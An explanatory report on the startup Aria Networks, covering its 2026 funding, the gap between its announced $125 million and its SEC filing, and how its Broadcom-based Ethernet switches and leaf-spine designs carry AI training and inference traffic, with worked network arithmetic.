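# Aria Networks' $125 million funding and its network for AI data centers

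## What does the network do in an AI data center?

On April 7, 2026, Aria Networks, a Palo Alto startup founded in 2025, announced that it had raised $125 million and put a network for AI data centers on sale. Babu reported for Reuters that Aria intends the network to work with any AI chip on the market, including Nvidia's and Google's.

An AI data center is a building full of accelerators, chips built for AI computation such as Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs or Google's TPUs. A cluster is a group of accelerators that can work together on one job. The network that joins them consists of cables, the switches where the cables meet, and the network cards (NICs) that connect the servers to the cables. Ordinary data centers have these parts too, but the timing of their traffic is different. A slow message in a web service delays one user, whereas thousands of chips in an AI cluster reach the same point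 in a calculation at about the same moment, exchange their results, and sit idle until the exchange is over.

A single chip has too little memory to train a large AI model and would take too long. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the traffic that training creates, shows why. Storing a model with 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the model) takes 200 gigabytes at two bytes each, and training typically needs four to ten times that much memory. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes. In the tutorial's test, one accelerator trained the small GPT-2 model at about 105,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second. A model ten times larger would have about 1.3 billion parameters, which is still tiny by 2026 standards, but if it ran at a tenth of that speed, training it on a trillion tokens would take more than three years.

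### From one accelerator to another

When an accelerator in one rack has computed a block of numbers that an accelerator in another rack needs, the network transfers it. On Nvidia hardware, the transfer usually begins in NCCL, the communication library analyzed in *Demystifying NCCL* (2025). NCCL determines which chip sends what to which neighbor, and in what order. The network card then reads the block directly from the accelerator's memory, bypassing the server's main processor, and splits it into packets, each with an address. If the cable is optical, a transceiver at one end converts the electrical signal into light, and another at the far end converts it back.

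The cable leads to a leaf switch, which serves the machines in one rack or a few racks. A chip in the switch reads each packet's address and chooses which port to send it through. If the receiving server is connected to the same leaf, the packet goes straight to it. Otherwise, the leaf sends the packet to a spine switch, which connects leaves to one another, and the spine forwards it to the leaf connected to the receiving server. That server's network card writes the data into the second accelerator's memory and sends back an acknowledgement.

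A leaf has links to several spines, so packets between two racks can take several routes. In the simplest scheme, the leaf applies a fixed calculation to each transfer's addresses to pick a route, regardless of how busy that route is. *Cisco Silicon One & Ultra Ethernet for AI Infrastructure* (Sivakolundu, 2025) gives an example in which two full-speed transfers land on the same link and each gets half of its capacity, so both run at half speed even though nothing in the network has broken. Cisco has a commercial interest in presenting this example, because it sells switches that spread traffic in other ways, but the halved speed follows from simple arithmetic.

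A typical modern server has eight GPUs and eight network cards, according to *Symphony* (2026), a study of how network transfers fall out of step.

### Scale-up, scale-out and the rest

The route just described belongs to the scale-out network, the switched network that joins servers and racks into a cluster. Accelerators within a server, a rack or a pod of racks are also linked by a second, much faster network, the scale-up network. Nvidia's version is NVLink. Bits in Flight's *Arista @ NFD40* (2026), a blog post on a talk by the switch maker Arista, gives speeds for each GPU of 3.6 terabits per second on the scale-up network and 400 gigabits per second on the scale-out network, a ninefold difference. In exchange for that speed, scale-up networks connect fewer accelerators. Sivakolundu puts them at tens to hundreds of accelerators and scale-out networks at thousands to more than ten thousand.

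Engineers call the networks that carry traffic between accelerators the back end. The front-end network connects the cluster to everything else, including users and the systems that schedule jobs. The cluster also loads training data from storage and saves checkpoints (copies of a partly trained model) to it. Cisco's diagram shows a separate network for this storage traffic and another for management, while Arista and the tutorial by Avesani and colleagues include storage in the front end. The data center's designer decides whether storage traffic gets its own switches. Arista also names a "scale-across" network, which joins data centers that may be 10 or even 1,000 kilometers apart.

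Back-end networks were a specialty a few years ago. In the second quarter of 2026, sales of back-end switches passed sales of front-end switches for the first time, according to the market research firm Dell'Oro Group.

### Ethernet, InfiniBand and RoCE

Two technologies compete for the scale-out network. Ethernet is the common standard in offices, homes and data centers, and many companies make equipment for it. InfiniBand comes from supercomputing, needs its own cards and switches, and has one dominant supplier, Nvidia.

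InfiniBand's early advantage was remote direct memory access, or RDMA, which it had from the start. In conventional networking, the operating system handles data as it is sent and received, often copying it several times, and at hundreds of gigabits per second that work becomes a bottleneck. With RDMA, the network cards move data between the memories of two machines with little work by their processors. RoCE, short for RDMA over Converged Ethernet, brings RDMA to Ethernet, and the current version wraps the data in standard internet packets so that ordinary routers can forward them.

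RoCE also has weaknesses. When a packet is lost, the sender usually resends it along with everything that followed it. To avoid losses, an overloaded switch can signal its neighbors to pause, but the pauses can spread and delay traffic that didn't contribute to the overload. Sivakolundu describes RoCE for scale-out networks as "Good, but can be improved upon", and an industry group, the Ultra Ethernet Consortium, has written a successor.

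Buyers have moved to Ethernet despite those weaknesses. InfiniBand held over 80 percent of the back-end market when Dell'Oro Group began tracking it in late 2023, according to ISE Magazine's *Ethernet is Winning the War Against InfiniBand in AI Back-End Networks* (2025). In 2025, Ethernet accounted for more than two-thirds of switch sales in AI clusters, according to Dell'Oro's *Ethernet More Than Doubles Size of InfiniBand as the Leading Fabric* (2026), which lists Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and xAI among the companies adopting it. Dell'Oro attributes the shift to buyers wanting more than one supplier because clusters have grown and parts are scarce.

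Ethernet's share of sales was still about two-thirds in the first quarter of 2026, though InfiniBand sales more than tripled. In Dell'Oro Group's *Ethernet Extends Lead in AI Scale-Out Networks Despite Strong InfiniBand Rebound* (2026), the analyst Sameh Boujelbene attributed much of that increase to upgrades of existing clusters. If so, Ethernet's share of new clusters was probably higher than its share of sales. Ethernet's lead widened in the second quarter. According to Dell'Oro Group's *AI Back-End Ethernet Sales More Than Double in 3Q2026* (2026), Ethernet sales for back-end networks more than doubled in the third quarter, and Ethernet also reached volume production in scale-up networks.

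These figures measure revenue, and switch prices have been rising. In *As Goes AI Compute, So Goes Ethernet Networking*, Morgan (2026) suspects that more expensive components account for a good part of Ethernet's revenue growth. He also notes that many supercomputing laboratories and quite a few AI centers still prefer InfiniBand. Aria has made the more common choice. Its switches use Ethernet and support RoCE, according to SiliconANGLE's *Data center switch maker Aria Networks raises $125M* (2026).

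### What crosses the network in training

The simplest way to train on many accelerators is to give each one a copy of the model and a different share of the data. Each copy computes a gradient from its share, which is a list of numbers measuring how a small change in each parameter would alter the model's error. The accelerators have to combine their gradients before updating the model, so that every copy makes the same change. A gradient has one number per parameter, so the exchange is about as large as the model itself. For the GPT-2-sized model in the tutorial, which has 128 million parameters, the exchange is 256 megabytes per update.

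In a collective operation, many accelerators exchange and combine data, and the operation ends only when the slowest one has finished. The best-known example is the all-reduce, which adds up a list across the accelerators and gives all of them the total. The crude method is for every accelerator to send its whole list to every other. With N accelerators and a list of S bytes, each must send (N − 1) × S bytes, which soon becomes impractical as N grows.

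The ring all-reduce does far better. The software arranges the accelerators in a logical circle and cuts the list into N equal chunks. At each step every accelerator sends one chunk to the next in the circle and receives another from the one before, which it adds to its own. After N − 1 steps each accelerator holds one chunk of the finished total. The finished chunks then travel round the circle for another N − 1 steps, until everyone has all of them. Each accelerator has sent 2(N − 1) chunks of S/N bytes. If every link carries B bytes per second, the time is about

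T = 2(N − 1)/N × S/B

When N is large, the fraction 2(N − 1)/N is close to 2, so adding accelerators barely increases the time. The formula leaves out the small fixed delay at the start of each step, which matters when the list is short. For short lists, NCCL can use a tree instead of a ring. With 64 accelerators, a tree needs about 12 steps in sequence, while a ring needs 126.

Take a model with 64 billion parameters on 64 servers of eight accelerators each, 512 in all. The eight chips in a server split one copy of the model among them, so each holds 8 billion parameters and produces 16 gigabytes of gradients at two bytes per number. Each then runs a ring with its 63 counterparts in the other servers, over its own 400-gigabit network card. Such a port carries 50 gigabytes per second, so

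T = 2 × 63/64 × 16/50 = 0.63 seconds

The crude method would take about 20 seconds.

If one link in one of the eight rings drops to half speed, all the data going round that ring has to cross that link at 25 gigabytes per second, and the ring takes 1.26 seconds. The other seven rings finish on time, but the update needs all eight parts of the model, so all 512 accelerators wait. The cluster has lost about 0.1% of its network capacity, but the operation takes twice as long. A slow machine, link or task that makes the rest of a job wait, like this link, is usually called a straggler.

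How much a slow link delays training depends on how much computation the accelerators can do during the exchange. Training software commonly starts combining the first gradients while the chips are still computing the rest. If the whole exchange overlaps with that computation, a slow link may add almost no delay. Otherwise, once the computation ends, every chip in the job sits idle until the exchange finishes.

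Splitting one copy of a model among several chips creates a different kind of traffic. In the usual scheme, tensor parallelism, the chips share the arithmetic inside each layer and need two all-reduces per layer on the way forward through the model and two more on the way back. In the tutorial's example, eight accelerators exchange about 50 megabytes every 1.5 milliseconds. By the ring formula, each exchange takes nearly 1.8 milliseconds at 50 gigabytes per second, longer than the computation between exchanges, but about 0.2 milliseconds at the scale-up speed that Arista quotes. Engineers therefore generally keep tensor parallelism inside a server or rack and use the scale-out network to combine gradients, which moves more data but happens much less often. Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a run of consecutive layers and passes intermediate results from one group to the next.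 Its demands on the network fall between those of tensor parallelism and combining gradients.

### What crosses it in inference

Inference, the use of a trained model, once put less load on the back-end network because a model that fit on one server sent little data to others. Two changes in how operators serve large models have increased that load.

Many operators split each language model request between two sets of accelerators, because the request has two phases that strain different parts of the hardware. In the first phase, called prefill, the model reads the whole prompt, which keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy. In the second, called decode, the model writes the answer one token at a time, and its speed is limited by how fast the chip can read its own memory. *ARK* (2026) calls this split common and cites examples including Moonshot AI's chatbot Kimi and a published setup that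 runs the DeepSeek-V3 model on 96 GPUs.

During prefill, the model builds a key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for every token so far. The decode machine cannot start without this cache, so any delay in moving it makes the user wait longer for the first word. A model with 80 layers that keeps 2,048 two-byte numbers per layer for each token needs about a third of a megabyte per token, or 33 gigabytes for a prompt of 100,000 tokens. One 400-gigabit port moves that in about 0.66 seconds, and eight ports together move it in less than a tenth of a second.

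*An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) analyzes a week of records from one application at Alibaba. In the median hour, the average cache transfer took 1.10 times as long as the average prefill. One cause is that AI agents add short tool results to a long history. The prefill machine computes only the new tokens, but the entire cache may have to move if the scheduler picks a different decode machine. This evidence comes from only one application, and the paper has reason to stress the problem because it proposes a new kind of network. Still, *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026) describes the same pressure and says that the need for RDMA-class bandwidth confines systems with separate prefill and decode machines to a single data center.

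The other change is the mixture-of-experts model. It replaces the single large block of parameters in a layer with many smaller blocks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. When the experts are on different accelerators, tokens must travel to their experts and the results must return at each of these layers. Some experts also receive more tokens than others, which makes the load uneven.

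Part of this traffic again consists of collective operations, and switches can help perform these as well as forward packets. *INC-MoE* (2026) considers two such operations that run at the same time, one that gathers data from all the accelerators and one that adds data up and gives each accelerator its portion of the result. With rings, eight accelerators need 1.75 × S/B to complete both. If the switch copies and adds the data as it passes through, the calculated time is S/B, which is 43 percent less.

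### How to tell whether the chips are busy

The standard yardstick for training is model FLOPs utilization, or MFU. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication.

MFU = (tokens processed per second × useful FLOPs per token) / (number of accelerators × peak FLOPs per second of each)

Training a conventional model takes roughly six FLOPs per parameter per token. "Useful" calculations are those the model itself requires, excluding anything the software recomputes to save memory.

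We again use the cluster of 512 accelerators, now with 2 million tokens per update. Each update takes 6 × 64 billion × 2 million, or 7.68 × 10^17, FLOPs. An H100 has a peak of about 10^15 FLOPs per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so 512 of them could in theory finish in 1.5 seconds. We assume 3 seconds, because no chip reaches its peak on real work. We also assume that none of the all-reduce overlaps with the computation, except where noted in the table.

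| | Time per update | MFU | Tokens per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-reduce fully hidden behind computation | 3.00 s | 50% | 2.3 million |
| All-reduce exposed, all links healthy | 3.63 s | 41% | 1.9 million |
| All-reduce exposed, one link at half speed | 4.26 s | 35% | 1.7 million |

Even with a perfect network, this cluster would use no more than 50 percent of its theoretical capacity. The other half is lost to causes inside the chips and the software, so a low MFU does not prove that the network is bad.

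The last column assumes a price of $2 per accelerator per hour and is a simple case of what Aria calls token efficiency. Babu defines the term as a data center's AI output relative to its running costs; Aria also uses it for output relative to time. For a company that sells its models' output, this measure is more relevant to the business than MFU. It also covers inference, where MFU is misleading because the arithmetic units are mostly idle during the decode phase, even on a flawless network, while they wait for data from memory. But token efficiency has no fixed formula, and it rises for reasons unrelated to the network, such as cheaper electricity, a smaller model or better software. A claim that a network raised it means little unless the model, chips, software and prices stayed the same.

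## How much did Aria Networks raise, and what has it done since?

Aria said it had raised $125 million. Two weeks later, it reported to US regulators that it had sold $73 million of securities in an offering of up to $100 million. The gap between $125 million and $73 million can be explained in several ways, most of which involve money that Aria raised earlier or separately.

Aria Networks announced the funding and its network's commercial launch in the same press release. The money came from Sutter Hill Ventures, Atreides Management, Valor Equity Partners and Eclipse Ventures. Gavin Baker, the managing partner and chief investment officer of Atreides, joined the board. The other directors are Stefan Dyckerhoff of Sutter Hill and Aria's founders, Mansour Karam and Subhachandra Chandra.

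Babu reported that the proceeds will go toward building what Aria calls "Networks that Think", its slogan for the whole product. Aria didn't say how much would go to engineering, parts or sales. The split matters because Aria sells hardware, and it may have to pay for chips and other components long before its customers pay for finished switches.

Aria also left out its revenue and its valuation, the price that the investors put on the whole company. Without a valuation, outsiders can't tell how much of Aria the investors bought. $125 million would buy a quarter of a company worth $500 million after the investment, but an eighth of one worth $1 billion.

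### What the $125 million covers

Press accounts differ on whether the $125 million is a single round or everything Aria has raised. Babu called it the company's Series A, and SiliconANGLE also described it as a single round, which had closed. Other coverage described it as total funding. Aria's press release doesn't name a series, so it doesn't settle the question.

A Series A is usually a startup's first large sale of shares to venture capital firms. Many startups have already raised a smaller amount from investors, often called seed funding.

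The regulatory filing is a Form D, a notice that a company sends to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) when it sells securities privately under certain exemptions from registration. Aria filed it on April 21, 2026, according to Innolope's *Aria Networks, Inc*, a web page that summarizes the filing. The form states that Aria had raised $72,999,939 of a $99,999,927 offering. The directors on the form are the same four people, and Steven J. Morgan is listed as a third executive officer, alongside the founders.

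The offering is therefore about $25 million smaller than the announced sum, and about $27 million of it was still unsold two weeks after the announcement. A single $125 million round sold entirely through this offering doesn't fit those numbers. Three other explanations do:

- Aria raised about $25 million earlier and added the full $100 million offering to it, including the part that investors had promised but not yet bought. This matches the description of the $125 million as total funding.
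- The $125 million was one round, but Aria sold about $25 million of it separately, outside the offering on this form.
- Aria counted only money it had already received, which would be the $73 million and about $52 million from other sales. If it then sold the rest of the offering, its total would have reached about $152 million.

The $25 million of earlier money fits the figures most closely, because it brings the total almost exactly to $125 million. But the matching sum doesn't confirm that explanation, and neither Aria's announcement nor Babu's report mentions an earlier round.

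There is better evidence that Aria had some earlier money, whatever the amount. A company must file its Form D within 15 days of the first sale, according to staff guidance from the SEC (2026). If Aria met that deadline, the first sale in this offering was no earlier than April 6, one day before the announcement. By then the company was more than a year old and had a product ready to sell, so it must have paid for that work with other money.

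Sutter Hill is the most likely source. Aria Networks wrote in the press release that the three other firms "join Sutter Hill Ventures as investors", and it gave Dyckerhoff the title of founding investor. Both phrases suggest that Sutter Hill was involved from the start, but they don't show how much it invested or when.

A Palo Alto company called Aureka, Inc. applied for the "Aria Networks" trademark on July 8, 2025, according to trademarkregistration.app's *ARIA NETWORKS*. Aureka may be Aria's former name or a related company, so any filings about earlier funding might not be under Aria's name.

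A later filing could show whether Aria sold the remaining $27 million, but the April 21 form may be the only one for this offering. The SEC requires a yearly amendment only for offerings that stay open for more than 12 months, though certain changes to the information in the form also require one.

### The founders' record

Karam, the chief executive, says in Pulse 2.0's interview *Aria Networks* that he has spent more than 25 years at networking and infrastructure companies. He began as a principal architect at RouteScience and stayed through its acquisition by Avaya. In 2006 he joined Arista, then a young company, as its first business leader. His job was to work with early customers to figure out what they needed and to bring Arista's first products for cloud data centers to market.

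Karam later founded and ran Apstra, which sold software for "intent-based" networking, in which an operator describes what the network should do and the software works out the settings for each switch. Aria also lists intent-based configuration as a feature of its product.

Juniper Networks, another network equipment maker, bought Apstra in 2021, according to *The 10 Hottest Networking Startups Of 2026* (Narcisi, 2026). Some accounts give 2020, possibly because they date the purchase from its announcement rather than its completion.

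Karam's record is relevant to investors because he has sold equipment to data center operators and built a company that a larger one wanted to buy. It is weaker evidence about Aria's switches, since Apstra's product was software and Karam describes his work at Arista as mainly commercial.

Much less is on record about Chandra, whom the Form D lists as both an executive officer and a director. Narcisi describes the founders as veterans of companies including Arista, Cisco, Google and Meta, but does not say who worked where.

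### From founding to late 2026

Karam started Aria in January 2025. That November, the Network World article *Apstra founder launches Aria to tackle AI networking performance* (2025) described the company's plan to focus on the scale-out network and base its product on telemetry collected at microsecond intervals. Telemetry is the measurements that network equipment and servers report about their own state.

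Aria made the product generally available less than five months later, on April 7, 2026, meaning that any customer could order it. Aria said the same day that it already had orders and was "actively deploying", but it didn't give the number of customers, switches or accelerators. The orders could be for a few trial racks or several large clusters.

*Upstart Aria Networks Unveils AI‑Native Networking Platform For The AI Factory Era*, from the trade magazine CRN, covered the product's release. Karam told CRN that month that Aria was working with systems integrators that specialize in AI, builders of neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out accelerators) and firms that manage AI infrastructure for others. Many such firms build or run clusters for someone else, so the final user of an Aria network may not be Aria's direct customer.

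On December 4, 2026, CRN included Aria in its list of the year's ten hottest networking startups. Narcisi reports no further funding in the entry and names no customers. The description of Aria's current business is based on what Karam told CRN in April, so it adds little about sales since then.

### Who has endorsed the product

The April press release contains twelve endorsements. Three are from Karam, Baker and Dyckerhoff, who all have a stake in the company. The other nine are from outside companies, though most of these also have some commercial connection to Aria or its market.

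| Company | Relation to Aria | What its representative praised |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Compute | Partner, possibly a customer | Aria's understanding of how AI has changed networks |
| Positron | Partner, possibly a customer | Its focus on getting more work from each chip |
| Blackfuel.ai | Apparently a customer | Control over the network and "measurable savings" |
| Broadcom | Supplier of the switch chip | Fast AI networks built on open Ethernet |
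| AMD | Maker of a network card used with Aria's switches | Better performance and insight with AMD's card |
| Amphenol | Supplier of cables and connectors | Telemetry from transceivers and cables |
| Supermicro | Server maker; relation not stated | Anticipating congestion before it happens |
| Dell'Oro Group | Market research firm | A design made for AI from the beginning |
| SemiAnalysis | Research firm covering chips and AI | Solving a bottleneck in AI connectivity |

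Broadcom and Amphenol stand to sell more parts if Aria sells more switches. AMD's statement partly advertises its own network card, which AMD says improves performance when customers deploy it with Aria's equipment. These endorsements are evidence that established manufacturers are willing to work with Aria, but they don't show how well its network performs in a customer's cluster.

Dali Kilani, the founder of Blackfuel.ai, has given the closest thing to a customer testimonial. He said that poor visibility into the network had left performance problems unresolved while costs rose, and that "an AI-first, autonomous approach" now gives the company control and savings. He didn't say how large the savings were, what they were measured against or how many accelerators the network connects.

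San Francisco Compute, which runs a marketplace where customers can sell back GPU capacity they aren't using, described a different benefit. Its chief technology officer, Eric Park, looked forward to delivering "precisely allocated compute" securely. A marketplace has to divide clusters among renters and keep their traffic apart, and a network could do that well without making any single job run faster.

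Positron makes AI accelerators, so it may be endorsing Aria as much because their products are complementary as because it is a buyer. Positron's founder, Thomas Sohmers, praised Aria for working on model FLOPs utilization and on model bandwidth utilization, the share of a chip's theoretical memory speed that a model uses. Bandwidth utilization is the more informative measure during the decode phase. Sohmers said that Aria's network makes Positron's hardware "perform the way it was designed to", but he gave no figures for either measure, with or without the network.

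Unlike Broadcom, the two research firms don't supply parts to Aria, so their praise is more independent. But Sameh Boujelbene of Dell'Oro and Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis commented on Aria's design and choice of components, and neither cited a test. Boujelbene's endorsement is also notable because Dell'Oro is a main source of figures on the market Aria is entering.

Neither the twelve endorsements nor Narcisi's December profile includes a measured result. A convincing result would compare Aria's network with a competitor's in an otherwise identical cluster, and give the cluster's size and its output with each network. Customers may have made such comparisons without publishing them, since cluster operators have commercial reasons to keep performance figures private.

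Even a published comparison would need careful interpretation, because Aria places its own engineers in its customers' teams. Aria says these engineers manage the work from network design to performance tuning and are part of the product, not an optional service. An early customer could therefore see a real improvement that came largely from the engineers' work. To find out how much the switches and software contributed, the customer would have to tune the competing network just as expertly.

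## How do Aria's switches connect thousands of AI chips?

Aria sells three switches, all built around Broadcom's Tomahawk switch chips. The number of ports on a switch determines how many accelerators a network can join before it needs another layer of switches. Network World's *Aria Networks raises $125M and debuts its approach for AI-optimized networks* (2026) gives the specifications:

| Model | Ports | Switch chip | Total capacity | Height and cooling |
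|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aria Switch 800G | 64 at 800 gigabits per second | Tomahawk 5 | 51.2 terabits per second | Not stated |
| Aria Switch 1.6T High Radix | 128 at 800 gigabits per second | Tomahawk 6 | 102.4 terabits per second | 4 rack units, air |
| Aria Switch 1.6T | 64 at 1.6 terabits per second | Tomahawk 6 | 102.4 terabits per second | 2 rack units, air or liquid |

A switch's "radix" is its number of ports. The High Radix model has the same capacity as the last one in the table but splits it among twice as many ports. A rack unit is 1.75 inches high.

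Liquid cooling suits racks whose accelerators already depend on it. A Juniper switch with the same chip and port count (64) uses liquid-cooled plates to draw heat from its processor, switch chip and transceivers (Juniper, 2026).

Aria planned to begin shipping its liquid-cooled Tomahawk 6 switch to customers in February 2026, according to Converge Digest's *Aria Networks Emerges from Stealth with 1.6TbE Tomahawk 6 AI Switches*. Broadcom (2026) didn't announce volume production of the Tomahawk 6 chip until March 12, so Aria probably shipped few switches, if any, in February.

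### Lanes, ports and buffers

Inside a switch chip, data moves as many parallel streams. A circuit called a SerDes (serializer/deserializer) merges them into one fast stream for sending and splits an incoming stream back into parallel ones. Each SerDes drives one electrical lane, and eight lanes make up one port on all three Aria switches. The Tomahawk 5 has 512 lanes of 100 gigabits per second each, enough for 64 ports of 800 gigabits per second.

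The Tomahawk 6 comes in two versions, one with 512 lanes of 200 gigabits and one with 1,024 lanes of 100 gigabits. Peter Del Vecchio, Broadcom's product manager for the family, told the trade site Gazettabyte that both use the same core and differ only in the small chips around it that hold the SerDes. Aria uses the version with 200-gigabit lanes in its 1.6-terabit switch and the other in its High Radix model.

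The slower lanes are useful because many transceivers and network cards still work at 100 gigabits per lane. To connect them to a chip with 200-gigabit lanes, a switch maker may have to add gearboxes, chips that combine two slower streams into one faster stream and split it again. Every gearbox uses power, adds a little delay and can fail. Converge Digest notes that the High Radix switch doesn't need any gearboxes.

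Aria's 800G switch also accepts three kinds of transceiver. Conventional transceivers contain a digital signal processor that cleans up the signal when sending and receiving. Linear pluggable optics (LPO) omit that processor to save power and rely on the switch chip's SerDes instead. Linear receive optics (LRO) keep the processor only for sending. This choice of transceivers also depends on the Broadcom chip. *High Performance Ethernet Solutions for HPC/AI Clusters* (Kalkunte, 2025) lists support for all three kinds among Broadcom's features.

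The chip also contains a packet buffer, which is memory that holds packets while the port they need is busy. Without it, the switch would have to discard them. Arista's *7060X6 Series 800G Data Center Switches* lists a 165-megabyte shared buffer for a switch with the same capacity and ports as Aria's 800G model, and Supermicro's *SSE-T8164S* lists the same buffer size for another.

A buffer of that size fills quickly. If two servers each send 800 gigabits per second toward a port that can carry only 800, the excess is 100 gigabytes per second. That would fill 165 megabytes in 1.65 milliseconds, even if the port could use the whole buffer. With eight servers sending, the buffer would last about a quarter of a millisecond. The gradient exchange in the earlier example took 0.63 seconds, hundreds of times longer than the buffer would last with just two servers. The buffer can absorb a short burst,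 but during a longer overload the senders must slow down or the traffic must take other routes.

The newer generation has less buffer memory relative to its speed. A Supermicro switch with 64 ports of 1.6 terabits per second can carry twice as much traffic as the older generation, but its 267-megabyte buffer is only 1.6 times as large.

### The size of a two-tier network

In a leaf-spine network, all accelerators can send at full speed at once only if each leaf switch has as much capacity to the spine switches as to its accelerators. So if every switch has k ports, each leaf uses k/2 to connect to accelerators and k/2 to connect to spines.

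In the largest possible network, each of those k/2 upward links goes to a different spine, so there are k/2 spines. A spine has k ports and uses one for each leaf, so there are k leaves. Each leaf serves k/2 endpoints, where an endpoint is one network connection to an accelerator or server. The maximum is

endpoints = k × k/2 = k²/2

and the network needs k + k/2 = 3k/2 switches.

Operators can raise k by splitting ports. A 1.6-terabit port has eight lanes of 200 gigabits, so operators can split it into four 400-gigabit ports of two lanes each. Halving the port speed doubles the number of ports and quadruples the maximum number of endpoints. Mouser's *Broadcom BCM78910 102.4Tb/s Tomahawk® 6 Ethernet Switches* (2025) and Juniper both list splits into as many as 512 ports of 200 gigabits for Tomahawk 6 hardware.

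| Speed per port | Ports per Tomahawk 6 switch | Maximum endpoints | Leaves | Spines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 terabits | 64 | 2,048 | 64 | 32 |
| 800 gigabits | 128 | 8,192 | 128 | 64 |
| 400 gigabits | 256 | 32,768 | 256 | 128 |
| 200 gigabits | 512 | 131,072 | 512 | 256 |

A Tomahawk 5 switch has half as many ports at a given speed, so it supports a quarter as many endpoints. Aria's 800G switch supports 2,048 endpoints at 800 gigabits per second and 8,192 at 400 gigabits per second.

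The 400-gigabit network in the table has 384 switches, of which 256 are leaves and 128 are spines. Each leaf serves 128 accelerators and has one link to each spine. If the network uses Aria's 64-port switches and optical cables throughout, the switches need 384 × 64 = 24,576 transceivers, each carrying four 400-gigabit links. A failed transceiver on a leaf's accelerator side would disconnect four accelerators, while one on its spine side would remove four of the leaf's 128 links to the spines.

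Smaller clusters need far less equipment. Four leaves and two spines could connect the 512 accelerators in the earlier example, each with a 400-gigabit card, at full bandwidth.

### Aria's claim of more than 32,000 accelerators

Aria says two tiers of its Tomahawk 6 switches can support clusters of more than 32,000 accelerators. Whether this is true depends on the port speed, which Converge Digest does not give in reporting the claim.

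The most likely reading is one 400-gigabit connection per accelerator, because that gives a maximum of 32,768 accelerators. That speed also matches the Pollara 400, the AMD card that AMD says customers use with Aria's network.

At 800 gigabits per accelerator, a single two-tier network of unsplit ports falls well short, connecting at most 8,192 accelerators at full bandwidth. Even if each leaf gave up full bandwidth and kept only one link to the spines, 128 leaves with 127 accelerators each would connect only 16,256.

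Designers can get past that limit by building several networks in parallel, called planes, and connecting every accelerator to all of them. Two planes of 400 gigabits would give 32,768 accelerators 800 gigabits each, using 768 switches. Four planes of 200 gigabits would give 131,072 accelerators the same speed, using 3,072 switches. Both designs use as many switches per accelerator as a single 800-gigabit network at its maximum size. Del Vecchio recommended this approach to Gazettabyte because lower port speeds maximize the number of ports.

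Planes complicate the endpoints' work, because each network card or accelerator has to divide its traffic among the planes. If one plane is congested, part of every transfer may arrive late.

The Tomahawk 6 also supports a "rail-only" layout, according to Broadcom (2025). This layout gives each position in a server its own network, so the first accelerator in every server shares one network, the second shares another, and so on. With eight accelerators per server, eight separate 800-gigabit networks could connect a total of 65,536 accelerators. Data going to an accelerator in a different position must first cross the scale-up network inside a server.

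The arithmetic behind Aria's claim therefore holds at 400 gigabits, and at higher speeds with planes or rails. The claim doesn't distinguish Aria from other users of the chip, because Broadcom advertises that the chip can connect more than 100,000 accelerators in two tiers at 200 gigabits per link.

### The cost of a third tier

When two tiers can't connect enough endpoints, the designer can add a third tier of "super-spine" switches that connects groups of leaves and spines. At full bandwidth, a two-tier network uses three switch ports per endpoint, one facing the endpoint and one at each end of a link between leaf and spine. The third tier adds another link per endpoint, with a port at each end, bringing the total to five.

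This count explains a comparison in The Next Platform's *The AI Datacenter Is Ravenous For 102.4 Tb/sec Ethernet Switch ASICs*, which covers the June 2025 launch of Tomahawk 6. Connecting 131,072 endpoints at 200 gigabits takes 768 Tomahawk 6 switches in two tiers. With Tomahawk 5 switches, which have 256 ports each, it takes three tiers and 131,072 × 5/256 = 2,560 switches, or 3.3 times as many. Tomahawk 6's doubled capacity accounts for a factor of two, and removing the third tier accounts for the rest.

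The older design also needs 1.7 times as many transceivers, close to the ratio of five ports to three. Del Vecchio told The Next Platform that optics use about 70 percent of the network's power. According to the article, the two-tier network uses about half as much power as the older three-tier one. Broadcom has an interest in this comparison because it wants to sell the newer chip. The comparison also combines a better chip with a simpler layout, so removing a tier alone would save less than half.

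A two-tier network has slightly less delay than a three-tier one. Arista says a packet takes at least 700 nanoseconds to pass through its 800-gigabit switch. The longest route crosses three switches in a two-tier network and five in a three-tier one, so at that minimum the two-tier network saves 1.4 microseconds. Over the 126 steps of a ring all-reduce among 64 accelerators, the saving adds up to less than 0.2 milliseconds, which hardly matters in an exchange lasting 0.63 seconds. It matters more for short messages that accelerators exchange many times a second. Congestion can add much more delay than the two extra switches.

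A network with fewer tiers also has fewer parts that can break. The longest route crosses four cables in a two-tier network and six in a three-tier one, and a fault in any of them can turn a link into a straggler.

Two tiers also simplify routing. In the largest two-tier network, once a leaf has chosen a spine, only one link connects that spine to the destination leaf. With three tiers, the spine must also choose among super-spines, and it may pick a route whose congestion the first leaf couldn't detect. In Broadcom's March 2026 announcement, Bob Wheeler of the market research firm LightCounting cites simpler load balancing and congestion control among the benefits of two tiers.

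### What SONiC does

A switch chip forwards packets by looking up their addresses in tables. Juniper says its Tomahawk 6 switch can forward up to about 38 billion packets per second, far too many for ordinary software to handle one by one. The operating system keeps the tables correct, sets up the ports and monitors the equipment.

Aria uses its own version of SONiC, an open-source, Linux-based operating system for network switches. SONiC divides its work among containers, separate software packages that administrators can restart or update individually. One container runs the routing protocol that switches use to exchange information about which addresses they can reach, and another monitors fans, power supplies and transceivers. The containers share data through a database.

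If a cable to a spine fails, for example, the routing container withdraws the routes that used it and records the change. Another container then issues a command through the Switch Abstraction Interface (SAI), a common set of commands for switch chips from different makers. Broadcom's software translates the command into instructions for the Tomahawk, which updates its tables. Tomahawk hardware can also steer traffic away from a failed link itself, according to Broadcom's announcement of the Tomahawk 5, so the chip doesn't have to wait for this process.

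Aria Networks describes its version of SONiC as "hardened" and "AI-native" but defines neither term in its April press release. A hardened version is generally one that a vendor has tested on particular hardware, fixed and promised to support. Nexthop AI, another switch company, also advertises "hardened SONiC".

A commercial version can include additions that make the system easier to use, as Supermicro's *SSE-T8164* describes. Buyers of that product must also purchase a support package. The related SSE-T8164S comes with Broadcom's enterprise version and needs no further license.

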